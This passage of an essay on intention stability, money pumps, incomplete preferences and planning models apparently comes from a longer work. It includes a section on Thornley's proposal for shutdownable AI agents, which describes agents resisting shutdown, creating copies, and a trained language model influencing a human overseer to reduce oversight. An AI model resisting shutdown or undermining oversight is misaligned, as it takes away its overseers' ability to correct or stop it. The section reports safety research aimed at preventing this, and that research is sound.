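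### Looking back with regret

Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains the argument of Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) using two principles. According to the linking principle, a rational agent doesn't adopt a plan if she expects to abandon it in the circumstances it was made for. According to the standard view, the rational choice depends on how the agent ranks her options at the time. Sophisticated choosers accept both principles, and resolute choosers accept only the first.

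Bratman takes a position between them, based on a no-regret condition. Other things equal, an agent who now prefers to abandon her plan should still stick to it if she would later be glad she had, and would later regret abandoning it. Karl meets this condition, but Ruth doesn't, because drinking the toxin would leave her ill the next day and no richer, and if she didn't drink it she would never wish she had.

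The two cases differ because Karl's preferences change and Ruth's do not. At midnight, in the afternoon and a week later, Ruth prefers being paid and healthy to being paid and ill. Only her circumstances change, since by the afternoon the money no longer depends on her, and from then on she never prefers to drink. Karl's ranking reverses at dinner and then returns, so his temporary preference conflicts with what he wants both before and afterwards. If it changed for good, say because he decided over the first glass that his work was worthless and never went back to it, he would have no regret and the condition would not support his policy.

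Bratman's 2005 essay explains why regret should matter. The usefulness of planning supports a presumption in favour of earlier policies, but an agent's present ranking normally overrides it, and ignoring that ranking would be "policy worship". However, a planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later. If she knows that she will regret acting on her present ranking, the ranking loses its power to override the policy. The policy doesn't become an extra reason for having one glass, so Bratman avoids bootstrapping. His second argument, related to his later work on self-governance, is that Karl's general policy has a better claim to represent where he stands than a passing preference for this particular glass.

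A decision theorist might instead subtract the regret from the value of the second glass. If the regret lowers that value by 3, the second glass is worth $8-3=5$ against 6 for stopping, so Karl stops. If it lowers the value by only 1, the second glass is worth 7, so he drinks it. On Bratman's account, the regret is a reason to distrust this calculation rather than a term in it, so even mild regret might be enough reason to stop.

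It is harder to say how much Karl's policy contributes. *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) raises a similar difficulty about a Ulysses who must pass a bar on his way home to Penelope. If he prefers going home all along, he doesn't need to decide in advance, and if he predicts that he will give in, it is unclear how deciding to go home changes anything. Likewise, if Karl had the same three rankings but no policy, he would still regret the second glass. That regret would still undermine his ranking at dinner, and his general values would still favour stopping at one. The policy matters more where those values don't settle the question, for example if he could equally well allow himself wine on Fridays or on Saturdays.

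The condition also depends on which later time counts. Karl may regret at eleven that he drank the second glass, but remember the evening fondly a month later. Bratman refers to an appropriate later time, but without an account of what makes a time appropriate, one could pick whichever time gave the answer one wanted.

Alberts, then a student at Rice University, makes a different objection. He reads Bratman as saying that Ruth should form the intention, take the money and then not drink. But she would know at midnight that she wasn't going to drink, so she wouldn't really intend to. This objection succeeds against the view Alberts describes, but Bratman doesn't need that view. The no-regret condition applies to what Ruth does in the afternoon. If she knows that it won't support drinking, the linking principle stops her from forming the intention. She ends up with nothing, like the sophisticated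 chooser, so a follower of Bratman has to accept that a rational agent can miss out on an easy million.

In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (2017), Hinchman agrees with Bratman that the perspective of later regret provides a compelling solution to the toxin puzzle, but he gives trust the central role and argues that the agent aims to avoid what he calls "trust-regret". In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017), he criticises Bratman and Richard Holton, and argues that someone who commits herself to an action expects her later self to be "swept along" by a story-like understanding of what she is doing.

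### Resolutions against expected desires

Bratman's regretful diner reconsiders at the table and still refuses the wine. Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, puts more weight on not reconsidering. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, explains that for Holton a resolution is a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. People make resolutions to withstand desires or beliefs they expect to form later that would stop them acting as planned. Holton thinks temptation often works by changing a person's judgment, so that at dinner Karl really thinks the second glass is the better choice. He then can't rely on the judgment that stopping is best, but he may still have his resolution.

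The second intention keeps the first in place because Karl has good reasons not to reopen the question when he expects to judge badly. It doesn't create a new reason to stop at one glass. Ruth has no such reasons for leaving the question closed, because the only thing she has to withstand is her ordinary wish not to be ill. She has that wish at midnight too, so she can't regard it as a passing distortion.

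Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that the second intention is any safer than the first. If someone resolves to turn off the television and work, her strong desire to know what happens in the next episode seems to give her as much reason to reopen the resolution as to keep watching. Liberman proposes that a resolution is an intention together with a *desire* not to reconsider it. The desire not to reconsider can survive because it comes separately from the person's wish to be effective at carrying out her plans.

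Bruxvoort answers that a tempting desire can outweigh this desire just as easily. She adds that effective people don't follow every resolution rigidly, since an athlete who never departs from her training plan is likely to injure herself. In her view, the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that doesn't feel it. That may be good long-term advice, but it doesn't help Karl decide what to do when the waiter comes.

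Liberman's objection is weaker if only some of Karl's beliefs at dinner shift in favour of the wine. He can find the second glass very attractive and still know that he always thinks this after the first one and always regrets it by eleven. The attraction of the wine is no evidence against that record, so he can keep his reason for not reopening the question.

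## Trading between goods that cannot be ranked

Ruth and Karl can rank all their options at any given moment, although Karl's ranking changes during dinner, but Ines can't rank all of hers. She owns a violin with its original bow, and a dealer offers her a painting in exchange for the pair. She has thought about it for days and prefers neither, so she takes the painting. A week later the dealer offers to swap the violin back for the painting but keep the bow. She has no preference between the painting and the violin without its bow, so she agrees and ends up with what she started with except the bow.

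Ines prefers the violin with its bow (A) to the violin alone (A-minus). She has a preferential gap between the painting (B) and each of them, meaning she prefers neither option but isn't indifferent either. Each time she traded, she compared what she had with what she could get, and her preferences allowed the trade. Yet the two trades together left her worse off by her own standards. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump, because a dealer can use it to get something from her for nothing.

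She didn't have to trade. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference, she keeps A half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time and ends up with A-minus a quarter of the time.

### Why indifference would protect her

Suppose Ines were indifferent between A and B, like the shopper with two equally good bookstores. If A and B are each worth 10 to her and A-minus is worth 9, she might still take the painting, but she would then refuse to swap it for the violin alone. In general,

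$$u(A)=u(B)\ \text{ and }\ u(A)>u(A^-)\quad\text{imply}\quad u(B)>u(A^-)$$

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, uses this difference to define the two states in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). If an agent is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of either option, however small, creates a preference. A preferential gap remains after at least some such changes, as Ines's does after the loss of a bow. Thornley thinks that these gaps are common. For example, someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them.

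A pair of utility functions can represent Ines's preferences, though no single one can. Suppose she cares about music and about how her house looks, and can't settle how much each matters. A, A-minus and B are worth 10, 9 and 5 on one weighting, and 10, 9 and 15 on the other. If she prefers one option to another exactly when it is worth more on both weightings, she prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either.

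### Completing the ranking or looking ahead

Ines could escape the pump by settling on one weighting. If the painting is worth 15, she takes it and refuses to trade it for a violin worth 9. If it is worth 5, she keeps the violin. But she would then have to act on a preference she has no grounds for. With the painting at 15, she should be willing to give the dealer the violin, the bow and anything else worth up to 5.

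She could also look ahead. If she knows from the start that both offers are coming, she has three plans: keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and end up with A-minus. The last is worse than keeping A, so she rules it out. If she plans to swap once, she will be choosing between B and A-minus when the dealer returns. Comparing them again still permits the second swap, so looking ahead doesn't ensure that she keeps to her plan.

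Predicting her own choice doesn't help much either, because her preferences don't determine it. To be safe, she would have to refuse the painting at the start, although she finds it just as acceptable as the violin. A resolute chooser avoids the problem by carrying out the plan she chose.

### Remembering what she turned down

Ines can get the same protection from a more modest rule, which tells her never to take an option worse than one she has already turned down. Let $S_t$ be the options available at step $t$, let $R_t$ be the options she could have had earlier but turned down, and let $y\succ x$ mean that she prefers $y$ to $x$. The options she may choose are

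$$C_t=\{x\in S_t:\ \text{there is no } y\in S_t\cup R_t \text{ with } y\succ x\}$$

| | Available | Already turned down | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dealer offers the painting | A, B | nothing | A, B |
| The dealer offers the violin alone | B, A-minus | A | B |

Ines may take the painting, but she may not then swap it for the violin alone, because she has already turned down something better than that. The rule needs an exception for bad luck. If the painting burns and she has to choose between A-minus and nothing, the rule excludes both, because both are worse than A, which she turned down. She should then ignore $R_t$ and take the better of the two.

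Like Bratman's filter of admissibility, this rule removes an option before Ines weighs it. But to apply the rule, she needs only a list of the offers she has turned down, not an intention.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves that a rule of this kind works far beyond the two trades. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans it finds acceptable now and drops any that another plan strictly beat at an earlier point. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, when its preferences merely permit this. Ines was unexploitable even without a rule, since she could have refused either trade, but she needs one to be opportunistic.

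Most of the proofs assume only that an agent's preferences never form a cycle containing a strict preference. Some also require the preferences to stay the same over time, which would exclude Karl. When outcomes are certain, an agent that follows the rule never ends up with an option strictly worse than another it could have had, even if it chooses its plan afresh at every step.

The result extends to uncertain outcomes if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The toxin puzzle violates this condition, because Ruth's payment depends on what she plans to do the next afternoon. Petersen shows that a sophisticated chooser who follows the rule doesn't need the condition. Sophistication alone does not guarantee opportunism when preferences are incomplete.

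### Should her past make a difference?

On Broome's view, Ines's decision to have the painting did not give her a reason to keep it. To say that it did would be bootstrapping, which he rejects in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, an essay that also deals with incommensurable values.

Another problem with this suggestion is that a small extra reason would settle a tie but needn't settle a preferential gap. If the decision adds 1 to the value of the painting, the painting is worth 6 on one weighting and 16 on the other, and Ines still can't rank it against a violin worth 9. The decision would have to add more than 4 to make both weightings favour the painting. A reason that large would also justify some bad decisions, such as Owen's purchase of the sports car, which was 4 worse than keeping his old car.

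Broome's wide-scope requirement doesn't protect her from the dealer either, because she can satisfy it by dropping her intention to keep the painting and then swapping. The rule about rejected options forbids the swap even after she drops that intention.

According to Thornley, Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, bases his case against resolute choice partly on the premise that a preference between options shouldn't depend on past events. Suppose Ines's neighbour Leo has the same preferences and has just inherited an identical painting. The dealer offers each of them a violin without a bow in exchange for the painting. The rule permits Leo to swap but forbids Ines, although they have the same two options and neither can get a bow. On Gustafsson's premise, this difference looks like a mistake of the same kind as finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

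The comparison with the meal is unfair to Ines in one respect, because someone who finishes a bad meal would rather stop, while Ines has no preference against keeping the painting. Dynamic Strong Maximality likewise never requires an agent to choose against its present preferences. It is therefore less demanding than resolute choice, which requires Karl to refuse a glass that he wants more at the time. Gustafsson can still insist that Leo and Ines should be free to make the same choices. But if both are free to swap, he has to accept that Ines can lose her bow without making a mistake, or say that her mistake was to have a preferential gap.

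### An AI agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley wants to build gaps into AI agents' preferences. An agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by running for longer, so it may resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he asked whether engineers could train an agent to have preferences that keep it useful without giving it a motive to resist.

Indifference would be too fragile for this purpose. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to the long run will make it prefer that run, and it may then resist shutdown. A slight improvement to the short run may instead lead it to try to bring shutdown forward. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, agents with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when they stop.

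Thornley therefore proposes that agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's states and actions up to shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Its gaps are also wider than Ines's. She would presumably prefer the painting to a smashed violin, but improving or worsening a trajectory never gives a POST-agent a preference between it and one of a different length.

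"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This seems to imply that a POST-agent will resist shutdown about half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between certain lengths, because every action leaves some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. He gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

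| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because resisting has an expected value of 1.8 and not resisting has an expected value of 1.2. A POST-agent has no preference between stopping early and stopping late, so it gains nothing by changing their probabilities, and resisting loses it a paperclip whenever it stops. Thornley compares it to someone who is getting a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

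He calls the resulting condition Neutrality: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between trajectory lengths. With further assumptions he derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, on which the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_{l\in L}u(X\mid l)$$

where $L$ is the set of possible lengths and $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of option $X$ given that the trajectory has length $l$. Allowing shutdown scores $1+3=4$ and resisting scores $0+2=2$. The formula leaves out the probability of each length, so the agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

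The argument covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers acknowledges that it also doesn't rule out a POST-agent creating other agents if that helps it at every trajectory length. He adds that exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

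### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training won't produce such an agent, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore make the reward depend on something that the agent can't observe. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round $i$, it receives

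$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

for collecting a coin of value $c$. Here $m$ is the most it could collect in a round of the length it chose, $a$ is how often it has already chosen that length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two rounds. In the third round, the best result is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses the long length again and about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for an agent without a memory, every optimal policy for this reward chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as it can.

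The reward was tested on simple agents in grids containing coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. After 131,072 rounds, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while those with the new reward pressed it about half the time. Both groups took about the same time to learn to collect coins.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this ranges from 0 if the agent always picks the same one to 1 if it picks each equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

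| Training algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The researchers hadn't expected the gain in usefulness. They suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

This measure of usefulness favours POST-agents because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, it is relative to the length of the run. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4, an agent that always takes the long run collects 4 and one that chooses each run equally often collects 3 on average, but both score 1 for usefulness.

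Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, whereas the same model trained with an ordinary reward always chose the long run. In 100 further prompts, the model could reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. The model trained with the ordinary reward did so 91 per cent of the time, and the one trained with the new reward did so 47 per cent of the time. Choosing between two options at random would give about 50 per cent, so the 47 per cent is only weak evidence that the model had learned to leave the overseer alone.

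In a newer experiment that addresses this problem, reported in June 2026, Thornley, Cullen and colleagues trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts in which each option led to one length with certainty. They then tested the models on 500 prompts in which the options only changed the probability of each length. As in the paperclip example, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. Before training, Qwen chose to delay with a mean probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Delaying was the most likely answer on more than half the prompts before training, but afterwards on fewer than 1 per cent of them for Qwen and none for Llama.

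Random answering would have moved both models towards 0.5, so they had learned something more specific. The researchers investigated this by adding prompts in which delaying shutdown gave a better score at every length, so that a neutral agent should delay. Qwen usually did, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama may have learned a cruder habit of not interfering with shutdown, which is safe in these tests but isn't the pattern of preferences that Thornley's theory describes. The researchers compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on an ordinary reward, so some of the change might have come from the extra training.

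### Would the gaps close?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with preferential gaps would play strictly dominated strategies, and Petersen wrote his proofs partly in reply. But a rule that protects an agent from money pumps may also remove its preferential gaps. Once Ines has turned down A, she always keeps B when the dealer offers A-minus. On Thornley's behavioural definition, she now prefers B to A-minus, which she didn't before. After enough trades, she might behave as if she had a complete ranking.

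Petersen calls this worry trammelling. He argues that if an agent knows all the choices ahead, picking one acceptable plan doesn't show that it prefers that plan. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and its destination is then predictable, but it still picked arbitrarily. If an agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, the gaps in its preferences can partly close, but only when new options appear.

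Petersen also proves a limit on this, assuming transitive preferences and no chance events. If the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can rank any two in the same group but none from different groups, the choice stays open among at least as many options as there are groups. For a POST-agent, the trajectories of each length could form such a group, so the choice between the best short trajectory and the best long one would stay open.

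A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it may stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that the test of whether the agent has a gap is what it finds permissible before it chooses. That seems right as an account of its preferences, but an agent that passes this test could still stop people from pressing the button.

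Thornley has a better answer to the practical worry. If the agent satisfies Neutrality when it picks its plan, it rejects any plan that gives something up to keep the button unpressed. He describes POST-agents' preferences as "complete in deployment", because there they choose only between options that leave every trajectory length possible. In that sense the agent does become a maximiser, but the quantity it maximises leaves out the probability of shutdown. The commenter's objection still applies where the agent can prevent shutdown without giving anything up, since Neutrality doesn't forbid it there. In tests of that kind, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent between delaying shutdown and not delaying it.

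An agent might also complete its own preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley replies that if engineers can train the agent to make a plan and stick to it, it has no reason to do so. He doesn't need to refute Gustafsson, because an engineer only needs resolute choice to be possible, not rational. But the experiments measure how agents choose between trajectory lengths, not whether they keep to a plan through a series of trades. The training also works by hiding the agent's earlier choices from it, but Ines's rule works only if she remembers what she turned down.

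## A planetary rover and whether a decision tree can represent its plans

Ines could protect herself by keeping a list of the offers she had turned down, but an agent that has to get somewhere seems to need a plan. Suppose a rover on another planet will reach a fork in its route tomorrow and learn there whether a storm is coming. The chance of a storm is 0.3. Exploring a crater is worth 10 in clear weather and 0 in a storm, and exploring a ridge is worth 6 in either. A decision theorist would draw a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the rover makes a choice or chance intervenes. The rover has four strategies, which is another name for policies:

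| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Crater if clear, ridge if not | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
| Always crater | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Always ridge | 6 |
| Ridge if clear, crater if not | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 |

The best strategy looks a lot like the plan of Bratman's traveller, who would take the evening flight if his meeting ended on time and the night flight if it overran, since both consist of conditional instructions. But the tree doesn't record whether the rover has settled on this strategy, just as the walker's forecast and utilities didn't record her decision about the umbrella.

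A strategy, like any policy, is also complete. Suppose the rover can stay at its base, which is worth 5, or set out for the fork. It now has eight strategies, four of which begin with staying at the base and differ only in what the rover would do at a fork it will never reach. Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, therefore distinguishes a strategy from a plan of action, which covers only the choices that the plan itself leaves possible. The rover has five plans of action: stay, or set out with one of the four rules in the table. A partial plan is a piece of a full one, such as "set out, and explore the crater if it is clear", which leaves open what to do in a storm.

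This definition can't represent a rover that has ruled out a third route, through a valley, but hasn't yet chosen between the crater and the ridge. Roy mentions an alternative from the logician Johan van Benthem, in which a plan assigns a set of actions to each choice. The rover's plan could then assign both the crater and the ridge to the fork. This is closer to Bratman's filter of admissibility.

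### What an ideal agent needs

Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argued that for an ideal agent a strategy already serves as a plan. He went through the functions that Bratman gives to plans, one of which is to control action. A strategy also does this once an agent has adopted it. An ideal agent has little use for a partial plan, so it doesn't need a hierarchy of ends and means to fill in later. A hierarchy may also show which ends matter most, but the agent's utilities already do that.

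An ideal agent then satisfies Bratman's norms trivially. It can't fail to choose the means to its ends, because its strategy leaves no choice open. Its intentions can't conflict with each other, because a strategy assigns exactly one action to each point of choice. They can't conflict with its beliefs either, because it never forgets a fact or miscalculates. Its intentions are also stable, because the tree already contains all the information that could arrive, and the agent took it into account when it chose its strategy. If the rover finds a storm at the fork, it learns something new but has already decided how to respond.

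Given these assumptions, the argument mostly works, but it is weak where it moves from a strategy to an *adopted* strategy. A strategy is a mathematical object that exists whether or not any rover follows it. This hardly matters when one strategy is better than all the others, because recalculating at the fork gives the same result. But if there are two equally good craters, one to the north and one to the south, two strategies tie at 8.8. A rover that has settled on the northern crater then differs from one that has settled on neither, even though the tree and its list of strategies are the same for both.

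Roy concluded instead that bounded agents need plans before they start comparing options. In his example, a couple are choosing between a concert and a football match. Either of them could also visit a relative or buy groceries, but they don't consider these options because they already intend to go to one of the two events. They also don't treat wearing a blue shirt to the concert and wearing a red one as separate options. Their earlier intentions have produced the small decision problem that game theorists usually start from. The rover's tree likewise has only two routes because the rover's designers or its earlier plans have excluded many others.

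Roy acknowledges a serious objection to this. If an agent must represent all its options before it can trim them, trimming doesn't help an agent that can't represent them all. He suggests that the trimming might be unconscious, or an agent might start with very few options and add to them.

### Adding intentions to the tree

One way to record the rover's decision is to add it to the model. Van Hees and Roy give the agent one set of outcomes that it intends to bring about and another set of plans, full or partial, that it intends to carry out. They then impose conditions that correspond to Bratman's norms. The agent's intended outcomes must agglomerate without becoming impossible, and any two plans it intends to carry out must fit together into one plan. At least one of its plans must also guarantee its ends. If $\pi(p)$ is the set of outcomes that plan $p$ might lead to, and $E$ is the most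 specific set of outcomes the agent intends, then for some intended plan $p$

$$\pi(p)\subseteq E$$

Suppose the rover intends to bring back a sample from either place. The plan "crater if clear, ridge if not" guarantees this, but "always crater" doesn't, because in a storm the rover would come back with nothing. The rover can't intend to bring back a crater sample in particular, since it doesn't control the weather. Van Hees and Roy accept this result. They think it reasonable to say that someone intends to buy a lottery ticket, but much less so to say that she intends to win.

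Their condition seems too strong in less extreme cases. If every route has a one in a hundred chance of a breakdown, no plan guarantees a sample, so under their condition the rover can't intend to bring one back. Nor could Davidson's man with the carbon paper intend to make ten copies, because he wasn't sure he would succeed.

For ideal agents, van Hees and Roy add that the intended plan must be a full one with the highest expected value. When plans tie, the intention can still determine which one the agent follows. A rover that intends to visit the northern crater can go there without valuing it more than the southern one. Davidson's judgments of desirability could not settle the shopper's choice between two bookstores in this way. But van Hees and Roy assume that the agent's intentions are already formed, so their model does not explain how the rover settled on a crater.

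Intentions that have effects of their own raise a further difficulty. On a clear day, a rover following "crater if clear, ridge if not" makes the same drive as one following "always crater". The difference in plans normally doesn't affect the drive's value. But Bratman describes two bombers whose intentions might matter to a court. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and frighten the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside.

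A tree with the two branches "bomb" and "don't bomb" can't distinguish Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber. Van Hees and Roy therefore add an earlier chance event that determines whether the school is empty. Terror Bomber would then bomb only if the children were there, while Strategic Bomber would bomb either way. If the payoff can depend on the whole plan as well as on what happens, the model can give the two men different payoffs for the same deaths. It remains unclear how a modeller should choose which hypothetical event to add.

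The toxin puzzle requires another change, because Ruth is paid for forming an intention. Van Hees and Roy make forming the intention a move in the tree. Ruth gets the highest payoff if she forms the intention to drink and then doesn't drink. But they also require that an agent who intends to form the intention to drink also intends to drink, so Ruth can't both meet this requirement and maximise her payoff. They prove that one can create the same conflict in any tree where forming an intention is a move and the agent could later act otherwise, by paying the agent only if it forms the intention to do one thing and then does another.

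### Ranking options by a plan

Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, keeps the agent's ordinary preferences and adds a second ranking based on its plan. The plan picks out a set of intended prizes. One option ranks at least as high as another if, in every state of the world, it gives at least as good a chance of an intended prize. For a rover that intends to bring back a sample of either kind, the two rankings differ:

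| Strategy | Chance of a sample if clear | Chance of a sample in a storm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crater if clear, ridge if not | 1 | 1 | 8.8 |
| Always ridge | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Always crater | 1 | 0 | 7 |

"Always ridge" is as good as the best strategy and better than "always crater" when strategies are ranked by the plan, but worse than both when they are ranked by expected value. Ranking by the plan therefore keeps the rover's commitments separate from its preferences, as Bratman's theory requires, but it ignores how good each sample is. It corresponds to a utility function that gives 1 to every intended prize and 0 to everything else, which Roy himself calls "coarse-grained".

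Roy offers a theorem that an agent using the plan-based ranking behaves as if it were maximising this utility function. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the plan for one event without another is what remains of the plan for the first after subtracting the plan for the second. Roy calls this assumption extremely strong and doubts that it holds for all agents. It would exclude a rover that intends to bring back a ridge sample whatever the weather, because subtracting its plan for storms from its plan for all weather would leave it with no plan for a clear day.

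The theorem also seems to have a gap. Suppose the rover can carry either a drill that works only in clear weather or a scoop that works only in storms. Neither tool is at least as likely as the other to get a sample in every state, so the ranking as Roy defines it can't compare them. Yet the utility function gives the drill 0.7 and the scoop 0.3. Roy calls the ranking complete, but it would be complete only if it compared overall chances.

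Roy's other proposal is closer to Bratman's filter. The agent discards every option whose chance of giving an intended prize is below some minimum, then uses its ordinary preferences to choose among the rest. With any minimum above 0, the rover discards "always crater" and then chooses the strategy worth 8.8. With a minimum of 0, it discards nothing and is an ordinary maximiser. Roy also lets the agent group options that achieve its plan in the same way, so that twenty tracks to the crater count as one option.

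The filter makes the problem smaller, but it removes options that the usual proofs of utility maximisation rely on. Those proofs assume that for any option of middling value, some gamble between a better option and a worse one is exactly as good. Discarding the worse options also removes many of these gambles. Roy has no general proof that an agent with such a filter maximises any utility function.

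### From trees to beliefs, goals and intentions

A BDI agent is a program, modelled on Bratman's theory, that stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its designers need a way to turn a calculation about what is best into an intention. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) showed how to do this by breaking a decision tree into parts.

The procedure makes a separate copy of the tree for each way that chance might turn out, then removes the chance events from the copies. The rover now has a clear copy, with probability 0.7, and a stormy copy, with probability 0.3. Each contains only choices and their payoffs. Rao and Georgeff call these copies goal worlds. Each goal world has a matching belief world, which may also contain options that the rover knows about but doesn't want to pursue. To form its intentions, the rover keeps only the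 best course of action in each goal world, which is the crater in the clear world and the ridge in the stormy one.

Their own example is a politician, Phil, who is sure to keep his seat in the House of Representatives if he stands for it again. He values that at 200, winning a Senate seat at 300, and losing the Senate race at 100. Standing for the Senate therefore has the higher expected value only if his chance of winning is above one half. He can commission a poll before deciding. If he maximises expected value, he commissions the poll and forms two conditional intentions: to stand for the Senate if a majority approves, and for the House if it doesn't. If he instead wants to make the worst result as good as he can, he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll finds.

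The translation preserves the probabilities, the payoffs and the best strategy. But the separate worlds don't show what the agent will know when it chooses. Suppose the rover had to pick a route before learning about the weather. The crater would still be best in the clear world and the ridge in the stormy one, but the rover couldn't match its route to the weather, so its best strategy would be "always crater", which is worth 7. The rover therefore has to calculate the best strategy on the original tree, as Rao and Georgeff do, and then transfer the result.

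Rao and Georgeff also point out that earlier intentions affect which options the tree includes. If Phil already intended to stand for the Senate, his tree would have no branch for the House. They leave the question of when he should reconsider such an intention for later work.

Gerardo Simari and Simon Parsons have studied how to translate the plans of BDI agents into MDP policies and vice versa. Translating the rover's plan into a policy is difficult because driving to the fork and then to the crater doesn't cover storms, so a modeller has to add an action for them. Translating the policy back is difficult because it only pairs states with actions and doesn't include the fact that the rover drives to the fork *in order to* reach the crater.

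One can also translate in the other direction, by following the best policy through the most likely weather. This gives the same short plan to visit the crater, but leaves out the policy's instruction for storms. A rover that always keeps to this plan gets 7 on average, while one that returns to the policy when it sees a storm gets 8.8. Without a rule for replanning, a translation can therefore preserve the rover's behaviour in the expected case and still lose 1.8 in average value.

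### Why there may be no best plan

All these models start with a ready-made list of options. John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who also designed AI systems, thought this hides the main problem. In *Against Optimality*, he argues that an agent can't choose rationally by ranking single actions, or by simply ranking plans instead.

His argument against ranking single actions uses a truck that can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, at some risk to its springs. Suppose that delivering each load is worth 10 and that the risk subtracts 4. Carrying both at once is then worth 16, and carrying either alone 10. An agent that compares these three actions will carry both at once, although two separate trips would be worth 20. The argument works against an agent that ignores what it will do next, but not against an MDP, where the value of carrying the gold alone includes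 the value of coming back for the silver.

Pollock's case against ranking plans is more troubling. On a clear day, exploring the crater is worth 10, exploring the ridge is worth 6, and photographing the sunset is worth 5. Exploring the ridge and then photographing the sunset is worth 11, and that plan still competes with exploring the crater, so the crater plan isn't best. The longer ridge plan isn't best either, because exploring the crater and photographing the sunset is worth 15. The rover can nearly always improve a plan by adding another goal. If it can adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it may never adopt any.

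"Ridge and sunset" can arguably count as a single plan even though its parts have nothing to do with each other. The gold and the silver are also unrelated goals, and the best thing to do with the truck was to make a trip for each.

Another reply is to compare only plans that cover the rest of the rover's existence. Pollock calls these universal plans. The rover can't add a goal to such a plan, because the plan already determines everything it will do. A complete policy for an MDP is a plan of this kind, and if the MDP has finitely many states and actions and a fixed end, at least one policy is optimal. So the reply solves the logical problem, but Pollock thinks no real agent could do the computation. If a rover distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings, it has to plan for $2^{300}$ situations, or about $10^{90}$. Pollock cites an estimate of $10^{78}$ for the number of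 elementary particles in the universe. The rover may also discover things its designers never thought to include, for example that sand of a certain colour is loose enough to trap it.

He illustrates the cost with a puzzle. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs 2 dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns 100 dollars if it works. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten, but never fails with the others. The player gets 300 chances to push a button and may pay a dollar to look at the table between pushes. People quickly see that they should push each button once and never look. A first push is worth

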